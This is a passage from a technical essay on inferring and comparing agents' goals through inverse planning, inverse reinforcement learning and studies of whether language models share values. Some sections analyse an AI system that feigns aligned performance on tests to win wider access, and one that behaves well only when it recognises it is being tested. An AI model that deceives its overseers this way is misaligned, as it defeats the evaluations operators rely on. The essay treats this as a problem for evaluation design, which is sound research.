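People watching a few moving shapes readily judge that one is chasing or helping another. Several research groups have built programs that make such judgements by inverse planning, which means simulating agents with different goals and checking whose behaviour matches the observed movements. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman et al., 2009) applied Bayesian inference to social goals in small grid worlds with two agents.

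Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *PHASE*, made a larger test with 500 short animations. In each, two agents move around a space with walls and landmarks and can push objects. An agent either has a physical goal, such as taking an object to a landmark, or a social one, which is to help or hinder the other agent. Its reward is

$$R_i = (1-|w|)\,R(s,g_i) + w\,R(s,g_j) + C(a),$$

where $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the two agents' physical goals, $C(a)$ is the cost of acting, and $w$ is 1 for a helper, -1 for a hinderer and 0 for an agent that pursues its own goal. Apart from the cost of acting, a helper therefore has a goal correlation of 1 with the agent it helps, and a hinderer has one of -1.

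The inference program guesses the agents' goals, social weights and strengths, simulates what such agents would do, and keeps revising the guesses that best match the video. It was tested on 100 videos.

| | Identified an agent's goal | Identified the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 99% |
| Inverse planning | 87% | 88% |
| Better of two neural networks | 49% | 77% |

The relationships were friendly, adversarial or neutral. Friendly pairs made up 40 per cent of the videos, so always guessing "friendly" would be right about that often.

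The high accuracy depends on the information the program is given. It uses the same planner and physics engine that produced the videos, so its decision model is correct. The list of possible physical goals is short, all three social weights start out equally likely, and the agents know each other's goals. Above all, an agent in *PHASE* helps another only because it values the other's success, so the program never has to test whether a helper expects repayment. When people controlled the agents, other people identified the relationship correctly 92 per cent of the time instead of 99.

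The label "friendly" also covers both cases where one agent helps the other and cases where the two merely have the same physical goal and neither cares about the other. An observer would have to tell these cases apart to predict what happens when the physical goals diverge.

With three agents, an observer has to infer who is cooperating with whom. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues studied this in *Theory of Minds* (2019), using nine scenes in which three hunters move around a grid with two stags and two hares. A hunter gets 1 point for catching a hare alone. Catching a stag takes at least two hunters, who split 20 points. Their model considers different team structures, from all three hunters working together to each working alone, and gives them equal prior probability. For each structure, it computes how likely the observed moves would be if teammates planned jointly and chose their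 moves with some randomness.

The program could often infer the teams from a single move. In one scene, two hunters seemed to be cornering a stag until one of them went for a hare, and the program reversed its conclusion. Its answers closely matched those of 37 people. People were quicker than the program to see two hunters as a team in one scene, and giving cooperation a higher prior brought the program closer to their judgement. The comparison shows that the program interprets these scenes much as people do, but it doesn't show whether either is right about the hunters' goals.

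A hunter can join a team here without caring about the other hunters. A hunter that cares only about its own points gets 10 from a stag shared with one partner and 1 from a hare. Distances aside, it should go for the stag if it thinks a partner is more than 10% likely to turn up. Shum and colleagues say that agents may cooperate because they will meet again, because their reputation is at stake, or because they care about others. Their method identifies joint planning but not which of these reasons produced it.

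### Agents that hide their goals

The ambiguity in the agents' behaviour has so far been accidental, but Clifton points out that in strategic settings, agents sometimes deliberately act to keep others from identifying their private information. When agents of different types all choose the same action, game theorists call the result a pooling equilibrium. The Responder that cares about its reputation is a mild example, because it turns down money to look like someone who will not accept unfair deals.

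Suppose an operator gives an AI system ten tasks and will grant it wider access if it does them all well. A system that shares the operator's goals will do them well, and so will a system with opposed goals that loses 1 on each task but values the access at 20. Both produce the same record, so the operator should be exactly as confident as before that the system shares their goals. Pretending stops being worthwhile for the opposed system only when its total loss exceeds 20, which would take more than 20 such tasks or a few with much larger losses. That may be hard to arrange, because operators are likely to grant more valuable access to systems that pass more demanding tests.

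Agents can also hide their cooperation. If the Partners know that an economist is watching how they react when demand rotates, they can charge 71.4 instead of 80. The economist would then take them for independent firms with rising costs. The lower price reduces their joint profit from 1,800 to about 1,763, a loss of only 2 per cent.

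## Choosing environments and choices that narrow the answer

An observer who can decide which options the agents choose between may learn more from a few choices than from years of watching. The best options to offer depend on which correlations between the agents' goals are still possible.

### Offering lotteries

Suppose both agents rank A over B over C, which puts their goal correlation between 0.5 and 1. To find out how much each agent values B, we can offer it a choice between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability $p$ and otherwise C. Agent 1 is indifferent when $p$ is 90 per cent, and Agent 2 when $p$ is 10 per cent.

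If we set the value of A to 1 and that of C to 0, the lottery is worth $p$ on average. The agents' utilities are therefore (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0), which have a correlation of 0.65. For any two agents with utilities $(1,x,0)$ and $(1,y,0)$,

$$\rho = \frac{2+2xy-x-y}{2\sqrt{(1-x+x^2)(1-y+y^2)}}.$$

We can find each agent's point of indifference by halving the range with every question, starting with a 50 per cent chance of A.

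| Questions put to each agent | Value of B to Agent 1 | Value of B to Agent 2 | Correlation interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 to 1 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.875 to 1 | 0 to 0.125 | 0.5 to 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.875 to 0.938 | 0.062 to 0.125 | 0.59 to 0.68 |

The first question halves our uncertainty about each agent but does not change the correlation interval, because both agents may still value B at almost exactly 0.5.

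This method assumes that agents maximise expected utility, valuing a lottery at the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by their true probabilities. Suppose instead that both agents treat a 10 per cent chance as if it were 20 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance as if it were 80 per cent. Their utilities are then (1, 0.8, 0) and (1, 0.2, 0), and the true correlation is 0.79. We can check the assumption by halving the probabilities of A and B in the two options. An expected-utility agent that is indifferent between B and a 90 per cent chance of A is also indifferent between a 50 per cent chance of B and a 45 per cent chance of A, with C otherwise in both cases. If an agent is indifferent in the first choice but not in the second, it violates the assumption.

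### Testing many outcomes at once

Amin and Singh recover the reward of an optimal agent when the observer can design any environment on a fixed set of states. They call two state rewards *behaviourally equivalent* if they lead to the same optimal behaviour in every such environment. They prove that such rewards differ only in their units, so identifying each agent's reward up to behavioural equivalence determines the goal correlation.

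Their procedure has two stages. The first finds the best and worst states. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or switch to the other one in the pair. Each environment eliminates half the candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. The second stage measures the rewards of the remaining states by letting the agent choose, in each one, between staying there and a gamble on the best or worst state. Because one environment can contain all these gambles, the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of $d/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. With 100 states, about 20 environments are enough to find every reward to within 1 per cent of the range of rewards.

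A constant reward fits the results of any series of experiments, so Amin and Singh require an algorithm to succeed only when the agent's reward is not constant.

An observer who can't change the environment can sometimes add a reward to it. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a person who brings the same private reward to every task, such as a preference for courteous driving, while each task adds a known reward, such as points for parking. If the observer sets the added reward, it can raise or lower the reward for staying in a state until the person switches between staying and leaving. Four demonstrations are enough to find the private reward of every state to within 0.1 on a scale from -1 to 1, however many states there are.

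If both agents value the payment equally, it also gives their rewards the common unit that measures such as collective alignment need.

The guarantee is much weaker if the observer has no control over which tasks come up. In that case, Amin and colleagues bound the number of times an observer who proposes a policy for each task will make a mistake, meaning that the policy falls short of the person's best by more than $\varepsilon$. With $d$ unknown rewards, there are at most

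$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

mistakes, or about 1,065 when $d$ is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. They also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm must make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Making no more mistakes doesn't mean that the observer has learned the reward. If the same task keeps coming up, the observer can copy the first demonstration forever and learn nothing else about what the person wants.

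### How a second environment removes the free function

For a noisy agent in one known environment, behaviour determines the reward up to a free function $v$ of the state. Cao and colleagues prove that if the agent has the same reward under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, or two discount factors, its policies determine the reward up to a constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "sufficiently different" into a condition that a computer can check. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if

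$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1,$$

where $T^i_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The $2n$ columns stand for the unknown values of the $n$ states in each environment. A rank of $2n-1$ means that the policies fix all of these values except for one shared constant.

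The two states x and y from earlier sections provide an example. Agent 1's rewards for the transitions xx, xy, yx and yy are (0, 1, 0, 1), and Agent 3's are (0, 11, -20, -9). At a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, both agents choose y 73 per cent of the time from either state. If the observer raises the discount factor to 0.6, Agent 1 still chooses y 73 per cent of the time, but Agent 3 does so only 27 per cent of the time. One way to raise the discount factor is to lower the chance that the task ends after each step, provided the agent knows about the change.

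Let $d$ be the value of y minus the value of x, and let $\alpha$ be the extra reward for moving from x to y instead of staying in x. The logarithm of the odds that the agent chooses y from x is

$$L(\gamma) = \alpha + \gamma d.$$

In general, $d$ can vary with the discount factor. Here it can't, because each agent chooses x equally often from both states, so $d$ is just the difference between the rewards for yx and xx. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

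$$d = \frac{L(0.6)-L(0.5)}{0.6-0.5}.$$

For Agent 1, $L$ is 1 both times, so $d$ is 0 and $\alpha$ is 1. For Agent 3, $L$ falls from 1 to -1, so $d$ is -20 and $\alpha$ is 11. These values are correct, and the observer can use them to predict both agents' behaviour under other discount factors. After we remove the shaping, Agent 3's reward for arriving in y is $11-20\gamma$. The correlation between its reward and Agent 1's is therefore 1 when $\gamma$ is below 0.55 and -1 when $\gamma$ is above 0.55.

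Both theorems allow the data to come from two agents, one in each environment, as long as they have the same reward, so data collected this way can't show whether they do. Suppose we watch Agent 1 at a discount factor of 0.5 and an agent with the opposite goal at 0.6. The first chooses y 73 per cent of the time and the second 27 per cent, which is exactly how Agent 3 behaves at those two discount factors. If we assumed a shared reward, we would recover Agent 3's, which neither agent has. To compare two agents, we have to watch each of them in both environments.

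Background knowledge can sometimes replace the second environment. Rawat and Rust report a result by van der Laan and colleagues (2026) that one environment is enough if the observer knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. For example, the observer might know that doing nothing gives the agent zero reward. Knowing such a policy provides one equation per state, as many as there are unknown values. But making the same false assumption about two agents can distort the comparison between them.

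### When the environments are too alike

A second environment can satisfy the rank condition and still be almost useless. In the example, the observer divides by the difference between the discount factors, so a small difference magnifies any sampling error. The table shows the error in $d$ for Agent 1 when the first discount factor is fixed at 0.5 and we record 1,000 choices from each state under each discount factor.

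| Second discount factor | Second principal angle | 95 per cent margin of error for $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.4° | ±0.4 |
| 0.6 | 4.4° | ±1.4 |
| 0.51 | 0.5° | ±14 |

With 0.51, the margin is 14 times the reward for reaching y. If we watched two copies of Agent 1 and estimated $d$ at 7 for one and -7 for the other, the raw correlation between their estimated rewards would be -0.97 instead of 1. Cao and colleagues warn that a reward recovered from two environments is stable only if the system of equations is well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the solution.

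Each environment has a set of changes to the reward that leave behaviour unaffected. The principal angles in the table measure how much the directions of these sets differ between two environments. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the first angle between two sets of dynamics is always zero, and that all the angles are small if the dynamics are close. A larger second angle makes the recovered reward transfer better to a new environment.

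*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses these results to choose which dynamics to observe. Observing the agent in very different environments helps identify a reward that transfers widely. If two environments are very similar, a reward learned in one transfers well to the other, but observing the agent in both adds little information.

The observer usually has to estimate the dynamics as well. Rolland and colleagues note that a rank computed from estimated dynamics can be misleading, because tiny errors can change it. To guard against this, they require the second smallest singular value of the matrix to exceed $\varepsilon\sqrt{2k}$ times the larger discount factor when each estimated transition table is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. This margin covers errors in the dynamics, but the observer still needs enough data on the policies.

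### Preferences that no environment reveals

Some preferences can't be inferred from behaviour, however many environments we try. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward isn't identifiable, even up to a constant, if the state includes an *exogenous* variable, which the agent can't influence and which depends only on its own past values. For example, an agent that loves sunshine and one that hates it have no reason to act differently if neither can change the weather.

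Suppose two agents each get 1 for choosing A over B. Agent 1 also gets $w$ when it is sunny, and Agent 2 loses $w$. If we give equal weight to the four combinations of choice and weather, their goal correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{1-w^2}{1+w^2},$$

which is 1 if neither cares about the weather and -0.8 if $w$ is 3. Their behaviour is the same in both cases. The hidden disagreement has no practical effect until one of them gains some control over the weather.

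Predicting an agent's behaviour requires less information than identifying its reward. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid of 400 states in which a random wind pushes the agent. Watching experts under four wind distributions did not identify the reward, and watching more experts revealed nothing further. But a reward fitted to those four experts produced the optimal policy under a new wind distribution. Their general condition is that any reward fitted to the observed environments will produce an optimal policy in a new one if and only if watching an expert there would not narrow the set of compatible rewards.

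They also simulated a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The matrix had rank 552, but identifying the reward required rank 799. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment) made it fully identifiable. Such an assumption rules out some rewards in advance, so it needs evidence other than the behaviour it helps to explain.

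### Refuting, bounding and proving agreement

Showing that two agents' goals differ is much easier than showing that they are the same. If both agents are optimal, share the same beliefs and strictly prefer the options they choose, then their goals must differ if Agent 1 chooses A over B even once and Agent 2 chooses B over A. Without these assumptions, different beliefs, different decision models or noise could also explain the different choices. For example, two identical agents that choose A, B and C 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time will make different choices 49 per cent of the time. For noisy agents, we therefore need to compare choice frequencies over many trials.

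Proving that two agents' goals differ gives little information about how closely those goals agree. As we saw earlier, agents with different favourites can have goals with a correlation above 0.999.

No finite number of matching choices can prove that two agents have the same goal, unless we restrict the rewards they may have. If every choice so far reflected a strict preference, a small enough change to one agent's rewards would not reverse any of them. Such a change hardly affects the correlation between the two agents' utilities, but outcomes we haven't tested can affect it a great deal. For example, choices between lotteries may confirm that both agents have utilities of (1, 0.5, 0) for outcomes A, B and C, while a fourth outcome, D, is worth 2 to one agent and -2 to the other. The correlation over all four outcomes is then -0.69.

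Now suppose we learn that neither agent ranks D above A or below C. The correlation must then be at least 0.45, even though D's value to either agent could be anything from 0 to 1. Two comparisons per agent are therefore enough to prove their goals are positively correlated. If the list of possible rewards is finite, a few tests may prove the goals are identical. For example, three pairwise choices per agent are enough if the only possible rewards are the six ways of assigning 2, 1 and 0 to A, B and C.

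These cases suggest stating the claim before choosing the tests. In the earlier example, showing that the correlation is below 0.9 takes only two lottery questions per agent, while estimating it to within 0.05 takes four.

### Picking the next test

A test is useful when the remaining hypotheses predict different results. The rotation of the demand curve, for instance, separated shared profits from high costs because the two explanations predicted different prices. Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for an observer with a limited set of environments. At each step, the observer picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of compatible rewards, whatever the agent does. This rule does almost as well as the best possible strategy while using only a logarithmic factor more experiments.

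That guarantee relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an experiment never eliminates more volume later than it would have earlier. The width of a correlation interval doesn't have this property. In the earlier example where both agents pick A, learning that Agent 1 ranks B over C doesn't narrow the interval, but then learning that Agent 2 does too raises the lower end from -0.5 to 0.5. A greedy observer, who looks only one question ahead, might never ask the question about Agent 1, so tests for two agents are best planned in pairs.

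In the earlier example, two copies of one program face a single resource that at most one copy can get. If both want the resource used, no matter which copy has it, their goal correlation is 1. If each wants it for itself, the correlation is -0.5. A copy that wants the resource for itself may hold back because it expects punishment. The table gives assumed probabilities that Copy 1 takes the resource.

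| Test | Wants it in use | Wants it for itself | Wants it for itself, but expects punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 is alone with the resource | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Copy 2 is using it, and would know who took it | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Copy 2 is using it, and would never know who took it | 5% | 95% | 95% |

To compare the tests, we can calculate how much information each one is expected to give about the copies' goals:

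$$I = H(\text{result}) - H(\text{result} \mid \text{goal}).$$

$H$ measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The formula subtracts the uncertainty about the result that remains when we know the goal. If the three hypotheses are equally likely at first, the solitary test gives 0 bits, the test with a witness gives 0.17 and the anonymous test gives 0.65.

The two tests with Copy 2 present would be equally informative if we wanted to know which of the three hypotheses was true. The anonymous test is better for our purpose because none of its information goes toward separating two hypotheses that imply the same correlation. In a real case, the probabilities could come from simulated agents, like the baselines described earlier.

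### Goals that change and tests that agents recognise

When we combine results from several environments, we assume that the agent's goal stays the same. If an AI system receives further training between two tests, a change in its behaviour may reflect a new goal. We can repeat the first test at the end to check for lasting changes. This check won't detect a goal that depends on the situation, because the agent may return to its old goal when it is back in the old environment.

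An agent may also recognise that it is being tested. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, warn that an AI system could feign helpfulness during testing and act differently once deployed. Suppose an opposed system has a 90 per cent chance of recognising a test and passes only the tests it recognises. If it recognises each test independently, it passes ten tests with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35 per cent. A system that shares our goals and always passes is then 2.9 times as likely to produce ten passes. But if there is a 90 per cent chance that the opposed system recognises all ten and a 10 per cent chance that it recognises none, the ratio is only 1.1. Ten variants of one artificial scenario may therefore provide little more evidence than a single test.

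Smith and colleagues recommend varying the agent's beliefs across closely related scenarios and observing how its actions change. In their example, a dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining even when the owner is clearly sceptical, a learned habit is the better explanation.

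With language models, this approach has two further problems. A prompt meant to give a model a reason to lie may instead change what the model believes, so that its false statement is sincere. A model placed in a fictional scenario may also be playing a character, so if two models act alike after receiving the same role, the similarity may come from the role rather than shared goals.

### Looking inside the agents

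Evidence from inside an agent can help where behaviour alone leaves several explanations open. In the earlier door example, knowing about Agent 2's false belief would have changed the inferred correlation from -1 to 1.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried to read such beliefs from GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, as it moved through grids towards a goal square. They trained a *probe*, a small program that predicts some fact from the model's internal activity, to reconstruct the map. The probe classified about 70 per cent of cells correctly. It placed the model and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average, but recovered the walls poorly.

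The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the reconstructed map. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. An observer who assumed the model's beliefs were accurate might have mistaken many of these errors for a lack of interest in the goal. But the evidence that the map guided the moves is incomplete. Altering the model's internal activity changed its choices only when the researchers altered all layers at once, and they call the causal link an open question.

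Their behavioural tests also show how an observer could infer a goal that nobody gave the model. When a key had no use, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. When the key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model collected it 67 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An IRL algorithm would probably assign a reward to the key, and two models trained on similar text might then appear to share a goal. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language model agents meet the assumptions needed to identify goals by experiment, such as optimal behaviour and perfect generalisation to new environments.

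There is stronger causal evidence for short-term aims. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct lists of two to four programming tasks to complete in order. They found 122 attention heads (components that bring information from earlier text to the current position) whose output represented the next task. More than 90 per cent of the time, they could get a correct description of the task from this output three tokens (words or parts of words) before the model began to write the code for it.

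They also moved this information between programs in different languages. When a larger set of 250 heads read the task list from another prompt, the model carried out that prompt's next task about 94 per cent of the time. The results suggest that the model keeps rereading the instructions, compares them with what it has already written, and works out what remains, rather than carrying a goal forward from one token to the next.

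This shows what each of two agents is about to do, which can reveal a difference between them before it appears in their actions. But the tasks came from the prompt, so two models with the same instructions should represent the same tasks whatever else they might pursue. We could learn that both agents are about to save coins, but not whether the coins are for bread or wine. Sen Sharma and colleagues also applied the method to a model that had been trained to give risky financial advice and had become harmful in other conversations too. The descriptions differed from those for the original model, but they compared selected examples and gave no error rate.

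To measure how often such a method is right about terminal goals, we would need agents whose terminal goals we already know. Smith and colleagues argue that attributing beliefs and goals to current language models is difficult at best, and that there may be no definite answer. A probe trained on uncertain labels can reproduce the mistakes in those labels, and it may make the same mistake about both agents.

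## A worked case: do language models share values?

Several research groups have reported that language models from different companies have similar values. In most of their studies, they ask each model to choose among options, summarise its choices as a list of numbers, and compare the lists. The models' answers are clearly more alike than they would be by chance, but it is much less clear that the models pursue the same goals.

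### Utilities that converge with scale

The best-known claim comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They described 500 outcomes in words, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and presented pairs of them to 23 models, 18 open-source and five proprietary. Each model had to choose the outcome it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the comparisons and swapped the order of the options so that a habit of answering "A" would not be mistaken for a preference.

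They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which each outcome's utility varies around an average $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. To compare outcomes $x$ and $y$, we divide the gap between their averages by the standard deviation of the difference in their utilities:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The language model then prefers $x$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, the share of the standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. If outcomes A, B and C have averages of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, the model prefers A to B 84 per cent of the time and A to C 98 per cent of the time. Doubling every $\mu$ and $\sigma$ leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the model's preferences don't determine the units, as with the noisy agents discussed earlier.

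The fitted utilities predicted choices better for larger models. Preference cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, fell below 1 per cent in the largest. Mazeika and colleagues then computed the cosine similarity between each pair of models' utilities and found that it rose with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam used to measure capability. They suggest that the models converge because their training texts overlap. They consider this more serious than an ordinary bias in the data, because utilities have enough structure to guide decisions. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

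Part of the rise in similarity may come from measurement error. Smaller models answer less consistently, so their fitted utilities contain more noise, and noise lowers correlations. If two models' true utilities have a correlation of $\rho$, the correlation between the estimates is roughly

$$\hat\rho \approx \rho\,\sqrt{q_1 q_2},$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the shares of the variance in each model's estimates that are not noise. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 for every pair. Two small models with $q = 0.5$ would show a correlation of 0.4, and two large ones with $q = 0.95$ would show 0.76. The large models would look almost twice as similar without having closer values. Fitting utilities to two separate halves of each model's answers would give an estimate of $q$, which an analyst could use to correct the comparison.

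The utilities also mix ends with means. In another experiment, Mazeika and colleagues described 20 small decision problems, each with two starting states and two final states. As models got larger, their utilities for the starting states more closely matched the value of the final states they led to. The match disappeared when the researchers made the transition probabilities unrealistic. A model's utility for an outcome therefore includes the outcome's usefulness for reaching other outcomes. This can make unrelated goals look similar, as the example of bread and wine showed.

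Outcomes that mention "you" raise the problem of agent-relative goals. If two models each like receiving things, such outcomes increase their measured similarity, even though the models might compete if only one could receive anything.

### Models sorted into types

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, used a test that assumes no particular form of utility function. He asked 39 models five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, a model had to choose one of 100 permitted combinations of answers, with each answer on a scale from 0 to 5. The permitted combinations changed each round, which forced the model to trade answers off against each other. If a model's choices are consistent in a precisely defined sense, some utility function explains them all.

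Few models met this standard exactly, so Seror compared each one with simulated datasets of random choices. Seven models were more consistent than 95 per cent of these datasets. If all 39 had answered at random, we would expect about two to pass, so most of the seven probably did not pass by chance. But the test could not distinguish the other 32 from random choice at this level. Seror notes that the limited options can force even a consistent model into contradictions.

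Seror compared the seven models by drawing about 20 answers from each and sorting the models into types, so that one utility function could explain all the answers within a type. He repeated this 500 times, and each pair of models shared a type in 24 to 48 per cent of the draws. He concludes that the models have a common core with real variation around it, and says the core may reflect regularities in the training data.

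Two models share a type when their compatible sets overlap, but this doesn't show that their utilities are close, as we saw with the two agents who both picked A. With only 20 answers from each model, the sets can easily overlap. The percentages would be easier to interpret if we also knew how often two samples from the same model share a type. If that rate were 50 per cent, two models that share a type 48 per cent of the time would be almost indistinguishable, but if it were 95 per cent, they would differ substantially.

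The models' ideal answers were also close to the middle of the scale, between 2.2 and 3.06 for the models that passed the test. A habit of avoiding extreme answers would produce this pattern whatever the questions were about.

### Ten models with nearly identical value profiles

The highest correlations come from *Knowing But Not Doing* by Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), who collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. Two models, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5, then wrote possible responses expressing each of the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, achievement and benevolence. This produced 15,000 questions with four options, where each option stood for a different value.

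Ten models answered, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones, though Grok-4 answered only a tenth of the questions. The researchers counted how often each model chose each value, subtracted the 10 per cent expected from random choice, and correlated the resulting lists of ten numbers. They didn't fit a utility function. The models and 47 people also completed a standard questionnaire, rating how well 40 short descriptions fitted them.

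| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Decisions of any two models | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Any two people | -0.79 to 0.98 |
| Average decisions of models and of people | 0.99 |
| Models' self-reports and their decisions | 0.32 |
| People's self-reports and their decisions | 0.41 |

Averaging could produce much of the agreement between models. Each of the ten numbers summarises thousands of choices, and the correlation ignores which option a model picked on any particular question. Suppose two agents choose independently among the four options in each question, picking them 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the time, depending on the value each option expresses. They will pick the same option only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if all options were equally likely, but over 15,000 questions their value profiles will be almost identical.

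The answer options may also affect the profiles. In Huang and colleagues' example, a separated parent learns that the child's father plans to introduce their son to his new partner without discussing it first. The parent could insist on being consulted, propose a meeting to clarify what they had agreed, focus on how much the boy will enjoy the day, or appeal to family traditions. Advisers with different aims might all suggest the meeting. If the options written for one value usually contain better advice, nearly everyone's profile will be high on that value.

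The correlation of 0.99 between the average person and the average model fits this explanation, because the shared profile isn't unique to models. The correlation would also fit with models having learned people's values from text. Comparing the models' agreement on each question with the agreement predicted from the ten overall rates alone would help to show how much they share beyond the profile.

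The models looked more alike than the people partly because they answered more questions. Each participant answered about 107 scenario questions, so each value came up about 43 times, compared with about 6,000 times for most models. If the true rates of choosing the ten values have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the noise formula given earlier gives an average correlation of about 0.7 between two people with exactly the same values, and above 0.99 between two such models. Sampling error of this size is unlikely to produce a correlation of -0.79, so the people probably did differ in their values. A fairer comparison would score the models on the same 107 questions.

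Huang and colleagues checked that their results hold under changes in the wording of the instructions and in the randomness of the models' answers. They also gave the models the questionnaire in Chinese and got nearly the same results. These checks kept the same scenarios and options, so they can't measure how much the results depend on the question set. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have seen the Reddit posts in training.

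The low correlation between self-reports and decisions has been described as a gap between knowing and acting. It also means that if a model has one underlying set of values, at least one of the two measures is a fairly poor guide to it. When two lists have a correlation of 0.32, no third list can have a correlation above 0.81 with both.

### Close together and outside the human range

In a much larger survey from September 2026, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and scored the answers on the same ten Schwartz values. They placed the models in the same space as about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. Because a model's answers to the same query vary, they treated each model as a distribution of answers.

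They report that advanced models cluster tightly at an idealised extreme. The two most different national groups in the human data are 0.484 apart, and most models are further than that from the closest country. The other study's correlation of 0.99 between people and models is compatible with this, because correlation ignores the overall level and spread of the scores, while distance counts both. Huang and colleagues also found a gap between models and people in their data, mainly because the models' scores were more extreme.

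The models also differ from each other more than the word "cluster" suggests. Zhang and colleagues put Gemini 2.5-Pro at a distance of 1.505 from the human average and Doubao 1.5 at 0.536, so the two models must be at least 0.969 apart, whatever direction each lies in from that average. The average distance between two people is 0.527. Zhang and colleagues also stress that values differ between model families and between successive versions of one model.

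Both studies included GPT-4o. In the survey, its three leading values were stimulation, universalism and achievement. On the questionnaire Huang and colleagues used, achievement was consistently a low priority across the models, and stimulation had little weight in most of them. The two studies score answers differently, which may explain part of the difference. But if a model's leading values depend on the questionnaire, the similarity between two models may too.

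### Agreement when no goal is at stake

Models also agree on questions that seem unrelated to any goal. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for single-word answers to questions with many equally valid ones. In one case, "oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91 per cent of those answers were "mustard". A common habit of giving the most typical answer is enough to explain these results, without assuming that the models share a terminal goal.

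The census also suggests that such habits come partly from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The most conformist models are extensively post-trained assistants from major companies, while the most divergent have had little post-training or have been trained to play a persona. Mazeika and colleagues propose that models converge because of overlapping text in the earlier stage of training, but this may be only part of the explanation.

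To interpret a similarity score, we also need to know what scores agents with independent goals would get. If their values are arbitrary, chance correlations are typically about 0.04 in size over 500 outcomes and 0.33 over ten categories. A correlation of 0.99 is far above both, but agents can easily exceed these levels because most question sets contain options that nearly everyone likes or dislikes.

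Suppose everyone agrees that half of 500 outcomes are good, worth 1, and half are bad, worth -1. Each agent adds its own independent preferences, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Two agents' utilities will have a correlation of 0.8 across all 500 outcomes and 0 within either half. An analyst who wants to know whether the agents share anything beyond common sense should report the correlations within each half.

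*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) shows how such a correction works. It compares the sentences that models and human readers pick out of web documents. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each picks 14. Two models share 8.7 of their picks and two readers share 4.1, compared with 2.8 for random picks. Much of this overlap arises because models and readers all favour certain positions in the text, so the study subtracts the overlap expected from a sentence's position and length. The remaining agreement is 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. For pairs that include a random picker, it is within 0.006 of zero. On this task, models have become more alike in a way that position and length don't explain.

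Shared training could still give models shared goals, just as people from one culture may want similar things because of their upbringing. It could also give them similar answers without giving them any goals. We can't tell which happened just from knowing that training caused the similarity. We also need to know whether a model's answers predict what it does in other situations.

### Whether one utility function fits a model

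In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether preferences like those in *Utility Engineering* extend to slightly different outcomes. They took 100 outcomes from that paper and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then asked models to choose between each version and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A model that prefers an outcome to a statement should also prefer an improved version of the outcome to that statement. A model passes for a given outcome and statement if its rate of choosing the outcome never falls as the outcome improves.

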